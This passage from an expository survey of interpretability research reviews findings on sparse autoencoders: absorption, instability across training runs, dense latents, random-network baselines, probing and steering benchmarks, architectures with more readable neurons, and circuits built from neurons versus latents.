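Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One latent detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it stayed at zero on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The second latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's was, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Setting the second latent to zero strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first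 letter of "short", but had no significant effect when they first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction.

"A is for Absorption" reports that a general latent often fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent covers, which is called absorption. It occurred in every language model SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and there was more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Anyone who used a single latent to monitor a model for deception could therefore miss some cases.

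Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that general latents should return if the dictionary is large enough. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE. The best latent for the prefix "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then improved again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents per text as the largest ones.

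That result fits the arithmetic for "short", since merging two features lowers the loss only if activating another latent carries a penalty. It suggests that a looser sparsity limit could prevent much of the splitting. But these experiments used embeddings of whole texts, and it is not yet known whether general latents also return in SAEs for a language model's internal layers.

### Same data, different latents

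The random weights an SAE starts from affect which dictionary it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. For one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30% of their latents. SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on total activation were more stable than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but does not give a full list of the features a model uses.

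Standard quality scores don't reveal this problem, because very different dictionaries can score about equally well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million tokens, reconstruction quality was close to the reference. But in one type of SAE for Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents closely matched a reference latent after training on 5 million tokens, and only 29% did after 50 million. One of the looser matches paired a latent for medical words, particularly about cancer, with a latent for mathematical expressions and code.

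These percentages may even be too high. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. SAEs with different starting weights would probably agree less.

Some of the disagreement between runs may be harmless. In 2026 work cited by Ghosh and colleagues, Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that change between runs contribute little to the reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that recur from run to run. If activations spread evenly across a plane, for example, many different sets of latents can reconstruct them equally well, so each run may learn a different set for the same plane. Researchers could then treat the plane as the unit of analysis instead of the latents.

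Common features are also more stable than rare ones. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on different collections of text and found matches for 26–59% of the SAEs' directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components. Features that occurred more often in both collections were more likely to have a match. The 30% overlap in Llama may be low partly because a dictionary of 131,000 latents contains many rare features.

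### Latents that are active much of the time

Not every latent is sparse. In one SAE that Ghosh and colleagues trained with a weak sparsity penalty, an average of 1,290 of the 16,384 latents were active on each token, so the average latent was active on 8% of tokens. The activation vectors this SAE reconstructed have only 2,304 numbers each, so its description of a token was hardly simpler than the original vector.

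Even in sparser SAEs, some latents are active on a large share of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun and Stolfo, 2025) found that many of them form pairs pointing in opposite directions, which suggests that they aren't just a by-product of training, as researchers had suspected. Such pairs make sense if the model has a quantity that is positive on some tokens and negative on others. A latent can't have a negative activation, so the SAE needs one latent for each sign, and one of the two is active on nearly every token.

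Sun and Stolfo removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents and trained new SAEs on what remained. Few new dense latents appeared, which suggests that dense latents come from the activations rather than a quirk of training. Some track a token's position in the text, and others affect how certain the model's prediction is. These functions are useful but always active, which conflicts with the assumption that features are sparse. The examples that activate a dense latent most strongly also show very little of what it does.

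### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE never reproduces activations exactly. The SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. When researchers change a latent, they often add back the part of the activations that the SAE missed, so that the model otherwise behaves normally. This isolates the effect of the change, but it also hides how much the model depends on what the latents don't describe.

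To measure the damage, researchers replace the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts text. They usually report the result as "loss recovered":

loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L_model)

Here L_model is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ is its loss when all the activations at that point are set to zero. Zeroing them ruins the model, so L₀ is very high and even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. If the three losses are 2.0, 2.2 and 12, the loss recovered is 9.8/10, or 98%, which sounds excellent.

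But an increase in loss from 2.0 to 2.2 can mean a large drop in ability. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on SAEs, and the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq prefer to ask how much training compute a model with the higher loss would have needed. Suppose that no amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, and that the part above 1.7 is proportional to compute to the power of −0.15. That part rises from 0.3 to 0.5, so the damaged model is equivalent to one trained with about a thirtieth of the compute.

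In 2024, Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a 16-million-latent SAE in place of the original activations, and it predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Compute is a more meaningful scale than loss recovered because each further improvement in prediction takes more compute as models get better. The comparison doesn't show which abilities the model lost, though, and a damaged large model may fail in different ways from an intact small one.

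### Random networks and a dead salmon

A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so its activations contain no learned features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether marked words in a passage were the ones that activated the latent.

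In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector. In the smallest models, the trained versions scored noticeably better than the random ones, which may be why Bricken and colleagues could easily distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that text is already sparse and a random network preserves its structure. If an input is a sum of a few directions, x = Σ zᵢdᵢ, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = Σ zᵢ(Wdᵢ), which has the same strengths zᵢ along new directions. A rare word such as "serendipitous" therefore has its own direction even after passing through random weights. An SAE can find that direction, and describing it as "the word 'serendipitous'" will be accurate.

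The other explanation is that random networks make their inputs sparser. In a toy experiment, Heap and colleagues passed sparse data and unstructured noise through a small random network. The two sets of outputs were almost equally easy to describe with a sparse code, although the inputs had differed greatly in this respect. Heap and colleagues do not settle which explanation matters more in transformers.

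They also found a difference that the scores did not reflect. In the random networks, latents mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while in the trained networks they became less tied to specific tokens in later layers. SAEs trained on real models seem to find more than word identity, but a high average score is not evidence that they do.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) connects this result with similar ones for other interpretability methods. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had not corrected for the number of regions they tested. The paper recommends also testing every method on randomized networks and reporting only results that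 exceed that baseline.

It treats false positives as the easier problem. The harder one is that several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well, so the data can't show which is right. The disagreement between SAEs with different starting weights could be an example. Two dictionaries for a trained model might both score far better than a random baseline and still disagree, so comparing them with the baseline wouldn't show which to believe.

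### Probing and steering

If latents correspond to a model's concepts, they should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by training probes to detect properties of a text. Latents are calculated from the activations, so they can't add information, but they might make the relevant information easier to find, especially when training examples are few or wrongly labelled.

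Researchers compared probes that used up to 128 sparse autoencoder latents with methods such as logistic regression on the original activations. The probes on latents did better on only 2.2% of the 113 datasets tested. Adding them to the methods a researcher could choose from didn't improve average performance, even when data was scarce or one class was rare. In one example, a latent identified English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99 (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

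*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering with 500 concepts in two Gemma models. A steering method had to make the model include a concept in its answer while still following the user's instruction and writing fluently. A language model rated concept inclusion, instruction following and fluency from 0 to 2 each, and a low rating on any of them sharply reduced the overall score. The simplest alternative to SAEs was difference in means, which takes the average activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction.

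| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The test should have suited SAEs, because its 500 concepts came from published descriptions of SAE latents. Choosing latents with labelled examples instead of descriptions closed most of the gap in detection but didn't help with steering. Inaccurate descriptions were therefore a large part of the detection problem.

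Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better steering from the same family of SAEs. They matched latents to the topic tags on Stack Exchange forums, kept the 50 best matches per forum that met their other criteria, and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several forums, the latents steered about as well as LoRA did in *AxBench*, but worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen started from the best matches, whereas Wu and colleagues started from a list of concepts, so the newer result shows that some latents steer well but doesn't show that an SAE will have a good latent for whatever concept a researcher needs.

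Defenders of SAEs reply that these tests miss the main use of SAEs. Kenny Peng and others argued in 2025 that SAEs are for discovering unknown concepts, not for acting on known ones. Difference in means needs labelled examples, so someone has to think of the concept first. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of supervised methods.

Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, studied a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, and found that a latent that helped to tell them apart mainly responded to punctuation. This led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space, so a probe could succeed without learning anything about style. They then showed that an ordinary probe would have revealed the same flaw in the dataset if they had examined which tokens activated it most. But they found the flaw with the SAE, which gives many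 directions to examine instead of the single one an ordinary probe gives.

Absorption and instability matter less for discovery, because researchers can test an idea from an SAE with other methods. Both problems still limit what researchers can conclude from a failed search. If one SAE has no latent for deception, another trained on the same data might have one.

### Features that are not single directions

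All the methods so far assume that each feature is one direction and that activations are sums of such directions. Joshua Engels and colleagues found exceptions in 2024. Several language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions. Neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, so a model could work out which day comes two days after Monday by rotating Monday's point 103 degrees. An SAE can reconstruct the circle with seven latents, one per day, but a list of these latents leaves out the order of the days, which the calculation needs.

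Other features lie along curves. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters so far in a line of text as a position on a curve. Each learned unit for this count covers one stretch of the curve. Larger dictionaries can divide such a curve into ever shorter stretches, so no number of latents would be the natural one. If curves like this are common, the stable features that Peng and colleagues expect from larger SAEs would be only part of what a model represents.

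Bushnaq has a further objection that applies even if every feature is a single direction. He imagines a model that represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space, where each dimension stands for an attribute such as size or furriness. "Elephant" is then a particular combination of these attributes. Some of the model's circuits read the elephant direction to recall facts about elephants. Others read the furriness direction, perhaps to predict that an animal will trouble someone with an allergy.

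The model uses all 1,050 directions, but no dictionary can give all of them their proper strengths. At those strengths, the animal directions alone add up to the whole activation vector, and so do the attribute directions, so including both would give a vector twice as long as it should be. A dictionary of animals makes the elephant circuit simple but connects the furriness circuit to 1,000 latents. A dictionary of attributes does the reverse, connecting the elephant circuit to 50 latents.

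Critics of this example say the model has no separate concept of an elephant, only a bundle of attributes, so the attributes are the right dictionary. They argue that it couldn't represent a small, furry elephant without changing what makes it an elephant. Bushnaq replies that some circuits still respond to that exact bundle, and that these circuits are very hard to recognize when described only by attributes.

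Peng and colleagues' theory doesn't remove this difficulty, because the most efficient description of the activations can differ from the one the circuits use. They prove that if activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, only one dictionary is efficient. Any smaller dictionary that is just as accurate needs at least twice as many active directions for some inputs. In Bushnaq's example, the 50 attributes are a smaller dictionary, but representing an elephant may take all 50 of them instead of one animal direction. The animal dictionary would therefore be the efficient one under the theorem, even though half of the circuits might read attributes.

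For this reason, Bushnaq wants to start from the weights instead of the activations. He would divide the weights into simple components, each responsible for one part of the computation, and then see which directions each component reads and writes. In his example, this would reveal both the elephant direction and the furriness direction, because the two wouldn't have to fit into a single dictionary.

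## Can a network be trained so that its neurons are easier to read?

Researchers who train their own networks can change the architecture or the training so that features are more likely to line up with single neurons. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 suggests that ordinary architectural improvements can do this for an image classifier, and several groups have tried to do it deliberately in language models. Their results suggest that design choices strongly affect how much neurons mix features. But most of the readable networks needed many more neurons or much more computing power for the same performance, and the exceptions may be less readable than they look.

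### Softmax linear units

In a standard MLP layer, each neuron applies its nonlinearity independently of the others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, made the neurons compete instead. If x is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons, neuron i outputs

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

The fraction comes from the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Neurons with large inputs get nearly all of the total, which suppresses the weaker ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). A feature also keeps more of its strength if it has its own neuron than if it is spread over several. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, but the first becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is about a quarter as long as the first result.

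This change seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Following the SoLU with a LayerNorm, an operation that rescales a vector to a standard size, removed this loss in performance. Models of 10 million to 50 billion parameters then performed as well as ordinary models within 5% of their size.

Members of the team then rated 660 neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they spent one or two minutes reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly. They counted the neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. At each of five model sizes, they rated 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model.

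| Model size | Interpretable, ordinary model | Interpretable, SoLU model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The other 60 neurons came from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU. This model scored about halfway between the other two. With 60 neurons per model, the nine-point gap at 64 layers could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggested that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognize.

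The LayerNorm also makes the ratings harder to trust. The raters saw activations from before the LayerNorm, but the rest of the model receives them after it. If SoLU shrinks a feature spread across many neurons and no single neuron is strongly active, the LayerNorm scales the whole vector back up. The feature then looks negligible to the raters but reaches later layers at a useful strength.

One of the researchers looked for this effect in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but the difference was striking.

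Elhage and colleagues saw the drop and recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since the models did better once they could again use features spread across neurons. But they had originally added the LayerNorm to make training easier, and easier training might also explain the recovery. They later became more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations, particularly when the architecture tends to make those activations look clean.

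### Mixed neurons without superposition

Bricken and colleagues trained models with the greatest possible sparsity, allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. This rules out superposition, because no feature can be a combination of several neurons, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things.

They explained this with an example small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose a text contains four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, which never occur together, and each is followed by a different token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and has to predict the next token from that neuron's state alone. The training loss for language models is cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

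If the neuron responds only to A, the model can predict A with certainty but must split its probability among three tokens the rest of the time, so the loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The mixed neuron gives a lower loss because it is on half the time, so its state provides a full bit of information, compared with 0.81 bits for a neuron that is on a quarter of the time. Pairing A with C would give the same loss, so the paired tokens don't need to be related.

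The result depends on the loss function. With squared error, both arrangements have a loss of 0.5. If A makes up 30% of contexts and the other three remain equally common, the neuron dedicated to A has the lower squared error (0.47 against 0.50), but the mixed neuron still has the lower cross-entropy (0.69 against 0.77). Sparse autoencoders are trained with squared error, which gives less advantage to mixing features in this way.

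Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes can't make a language model fully monosemantic, but their example assumes a shortage of neurons. With three neurons, the model could use one each for A, B and C, represent D by activating none of them, and predict every token correctly. A layer that allows only one active neuron at a time has a severe shortage, because it can distinguish only about as many situations as it has neurons.

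### More neurons, fewer of them active

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) combined sparse activations with much wider layers. They trained 35 small language models on simple children's stories, varying the number of neurons and how many could be active at once. In their main model, each of the five layers has 8,192 MLP neurons, and only the eight with the largest activations affect the output for each token.

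A language model described each of 100 random neurons from the examples that activated it most, then used the description to tell examples that activated the neuron from examples that didn't. Its accuracy averaged 87% for the sparse model and 61% for a dense model with the same prediction loss, compared with 50% for guessing. The test probably favours neurons that are rarely active, because a random example that doesn't activate such a neuron seldom resembles what the neuron responds to. But when the researchers examined 20 random neurons at several activation strengths, they found a specific concept for each. One responded to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story.

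The dense model needed only 1,024 neurons per layer to reach the same loss, so the readable neurons required layers eight times as wide. Width alone wasn't enough to make neurons readable, since a dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer scored only 67%. Making an already sparse model sparser takes a smaller increase in width. The researchers fitted the loss to the formula 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015), where M is proportional to the number of neurons and K is the number active. By this formula, reducing the active neurons from 64 to eight at the same loss requires about 2.3 times as many neurons in total. Nobody has shown that this holds for larger models or more varied text.

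Korznikov and colleagues also used the sparse layers to test learned dictionaries, because each layer's output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors. They gave a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity, then measured the cosine similarity between each neuron's output vector and the best-matching latent. The average was 0.47 for the autoencoder and 0.71 for the transcoder, compared with about 0.24 for random directions. The autoencoder therefore recovered the vectors poorly even though its assumptions about the data were correct.

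In another experiment, the researchers trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of one of the sparse layers. The dense neurons mixed the roles of different sparse neurons. For example, one combined a sparse neuron that responds to "own" and promotes names of body parts with another that responds to "upon" and promotes expressions of time. By their measure, a dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons, while 80% of a sparse neuron's activity went to about 20 dense ones.

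The figure of 150 may be too high. Even sparse neurons that were rarely active together shared about 56% of their distribution over the dense neurons, which suggests that some dense neurons were active for almost everything. Still, the experiment shows that compression can turn readable neurons into mixed ones in a layer trained on real text.

Compression differs somewhat from ordinary training, because the dense layer had to copy functions that another network had learned with eight times as many neurons. A network that starts out narrow could learn different functions, as Cammarata's ten-neuron layer in InceptionV1 seems to have done. But the dense story model with 1,024 neurons per layer started out narrow, and its neurons scored only 61%. In these small models, mixing wasn't necessary for good predictions, but avoiding it required both extra neurons and a limit on how many could be active.

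### Removing connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the weights instead. They trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also kept about one activation in four, a much looser limit than in the story models.

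A neuron with few connections can read from or write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many coordinates. Limiting the connections also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating its axes would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could perform the task with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%. They froze all other units at their average activations. They measured the size of the resulting circuit by counting the nonzero weights between the remaining units.

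Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. Part of this difference comes from the counting method. If ten neurons read from ten coordinates, a dense model has 100 connections between them, while a sparse model has only those that remain after training. But removing the small circuits severely harmed performance on the tasks, so they weren't just one of several ways the model could reach the answer.

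The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause errors. Such lists did cause errors, both in the complete sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is stronger evidence for the explanation than its fit to the examples used to develop it.

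Not all the neurons were monosemantic. Some kept their task meaning across all the training text, but others didn't. Circuits for more complex tasks still spread concepts over several units that also did other things. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights in the same way. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

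| Model | Nonzero weights that reliably passed |
|---|---|
| Weight-sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Weight-sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Dense story model with the same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helped, but most of the surviving weights still had no short description that passed. Dense training did worse partly because a dense model spreads its computation over many more weights, so removing one usually has too small an effect to describe reliably.

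Gao and colleagues estimate that their weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Much of an AI chip's speed comes from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. In an H100 chip, these units do about 16 times as much arithmetic per second as the rest of the chip, but they can't process scattered nonzero weights efficiently. Larger sparse models gave a better trade-off between performance and circuit size, but the researchers found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match dense ones in efficiency.

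So they also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect. If this approach works more widely, a small sparse model could help explain part of a large dense one without replacing it.

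### Units that are either on or off

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) built a 125-million-parameter model from units with values between 0 and 1. Each MLP unit combines two such values, A and B, into either A × B ("A and B") or A × (1 − B) ("A and not B"). Training adds a penalty of v(1 − v) for each value v. The penalty is largest at 0.5, so it pushes values towards 0 or 1.

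On its own, this penalty ruined the model. A unit that is always off has a penalty of zero, just like one that switches cleanly between 0 and 1, because the average penalty is μ(1 − μ) minus the variance, where μ is the value's mean. Most units became constant, and only 2% of the MLP values were both decisive and dependent on the input. Oskin added a second penalty for values with too little variance, which raised the share to 25%. The share reached 78% when each unit could also learn how much to blend its operation with a conventional nonlinearity. The finished model performed about as well as a conventional one of the same size.

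The 78% measures how cleanly the units switch on or off, not whether each has one meaning, so a unit that switches on cleanly for both cat faces and car fronts would count. The share also depends on a threshold that many units barely pass, and it can change by tens of percentage points during training. Only 38.7% of the MLP units had an output that pointed to a nameable category of words. Features tied to particular tokens tended to have their own units, but the model still spread abstract concepts over many units, especially in deeper layers.

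## Can behaviour be traced through neurons as compactly as through learned units?

Few developers are likely to accept much wider or slower models just to make neurons easier to interpret, so researchers also have to explain networks as they are. Most of the evidence on such networks so far concerns what activates a unit. Units also differ in their effect on the output, and by that standard a set of units is good if a few of them account for a behaviour. Latents seemed much better by this standard until January 2026, when Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits about as small as latent circuits on the grammar task that had favoured latents. It is much less certain how far their result extends to ordinary text.

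### Removing one unit at a time

The simplest test of what a unit does is ablation, in which a researcher fixes its activation at a constant value and measures what the network can no longer do. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used it to find out whether units that respond mainly to one class of image matter more than others. They held one unit (or one whole filter) at zero for every test image and measured how much the classifier's loss rose. They then compared this with the unit's selectivity:

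selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation on all other classes. A unit that averages 8 on cats and 2 on all other classes has a selectivity of 0.6.

Morcos and colleagues found that more selective units were not more important to a network. In a network that recognized handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had a correlation of only 0.095 with the damage caused by removing it. In a classifier of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to do less harm, though nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. The researchers warned that studying highly selective units may be misleading, but noted that they had measured selectivity for classes and not for features, such as a texture or a part of an object.

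Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance was the wrong thing to measure. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, they removed a filter that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point loss on one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points.

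For more than half of the filters in the last convolutional layer, removing the filter lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and removing more selective filters tended to cause larger losses. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because some class will do worse by chance. But the classes that lost the most accuracy matched what the filters responded to. For example, removing a waterfall filter mainly lowered accuracy on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs.

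### A test that favoured latents

In language models, researchers usually ask how many units it takes to produce one behaviour. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, chose subject-verb agreement, in which the model has to pick the form of the verb that fits the subject:

| Text so far | Correct verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
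| The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

Each sentence has a counterpart whose subject differs in number, such as "The parent". Marks and colleagues estimated how much each unit's change between the two sentences affects the model's preference for the correct verb. They put the units with the largest effects in the circuit and held all the others at their average activations (mean ablation), so those other units carried no information about whether a particular subject was singular or plural.

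Two scores describe the result. Let m be the correct verb's score minus the wrong verb's, averaged over sentences. M is the full model, C is the circuit, M∖C is everything except the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every unit held at its average:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 4 for the full model and 0.5 with everything ablated. If m is 3.3 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is 2.8/3.5, or 0.8. If m is 0.85 with only the circuit removed, completeness is 0.35/3.5, or 0.1. Completeness can reveal redundancy that faithfulness misses. When two sets of units can each do the job, either set is faithful by itself, but the model still succeeds without it, so its completeness score is well above 0.

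In the small model Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 latents were enough to account for most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Removing a few nodes from the latent circuits destroyed the model's ability to choose the right verb, but hundreds of neurons had to be removed to have the same effect.

Marks and colleagues also used their latents to reduce a classifier's reliance on gender. They had trained it to recognize people's professions from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly, so it learned to rely on gender. Its accuracy on balanced data was 61.9%. After a person inspected the circuit and removed latents that seemed irrelevant to profession, accuracy rose to 88.5%. A comparison method that removed neurons reached 75.5%.

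The set-up helped the latents by allowing their circuits to include error nodes, each of which stands for everything that one SAE failed to reconstruct at one position. An error node is a whole vector, so counting it as a single unit makes a circuit look smaller than it is. Marks and colleagues acknowledged this and also tested circuits without error nodes. Removing the MLP and attention error nodes did limited harm, but removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the model.

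A footnote also defines a neuron as any direction along an axis, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. Marks and colleagues trained their SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, and used the coordinates of those same vectors as neurons. None of these vectors has a privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect their coordinates to work well.

### Measuring before the down projection

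Arora and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 sentence pairs to find each circuit and 40 new pairs to test it. They changed where they measured the neurons and how they chose them.

In the down projection, an MLP layer multiplies each neuron's output vector by that neuron's activation and adds up the results. An analyst can measure the layer before this step, as neuron activations, or after it, as coordinates of the sum. Each layer in Llama has 14,336 neurons, and the sum has 4,096 coordinates. Suppose a single neuron determines the verb. A circuit made of neurons needs only that neuron, but a circuit made of coordinates has to include a large share of the 4,096, because the neuron's output vector changes nearly all of them a little.

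Measuring before the down projection instead of after it made circuits about 100 times smaller. The reduction was similar in Gemma-2-2B. The choice of where to measure explains most of the earlier gap, but circuits made of latents were still somewhat smaller.

The remaining difference came from how the researchers selected units. Ablating every neuron separately would take far too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a very small change in a unit. A single gradient can be misleading when the change is larger. Suppose the output is ReLU(a − 1) and a falls from 2 to 0. The output falls from 1 to 0, but the gradient at a = 2 is 1, which predicts a fall of 2. Integrated gradients, the method Marks and colleagues used, averages the gradient over several points between the two values. Here the gradient is 1 for half the range and 0 for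 the rest, so the average is 0.5 and the predicted fall is 1, which is correct. In deep networks, however, the average can be noisy, and each point requires another pass through the model.

Arora and colleagues replaced it with relevance patching (RelP), which needs only one pass. RelP treats each nonlinearity as multiplication by a constant. For SiLU(z) = z × σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the constant is the current value of σ(z). At z = −1.28, SiLU is at its lowest point, so the ordinary gradient is zero and would attribute none of the output of −0.28 to z. Holding σ(z) at 0.22 attributes all of it to z. RelP also halves the gradient where a gated neuron multiplies two numbers. For 3 × 2 = 6, each number times its gradient is 6, so without the halving the attributions would add up to 12.

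With RelP, about 200 neurons, each counted at a single token position, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has 458,752 neurons at every position. RelP improved circuits made of latents from SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly, so the gap between them and the neuron circuits closed. The neuron circuits also needed no error nodes, because neurons have no reconstruction error.

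Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, had compared the method's estimates with the effects of real interventions on eight models. The estimates were closer to those effects than the single-gradient shortcut's were, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Arora and colleagues found that RelP only tied with a single-gradient method on average on a separate benchmark, where circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLP layers, so its advantage may depend on the size of the units.

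The final scores come from ablations in the original model, so a flawed selection method can't make a circuit look better than it is. The finding that about 200 neurons are enough is therefore solid for these sentences. The finding that neurons and latents do equally well is weaker, because the selection method can miss smaller circuits, and one better suited to latents might still find them.

### From Dallas to Austin

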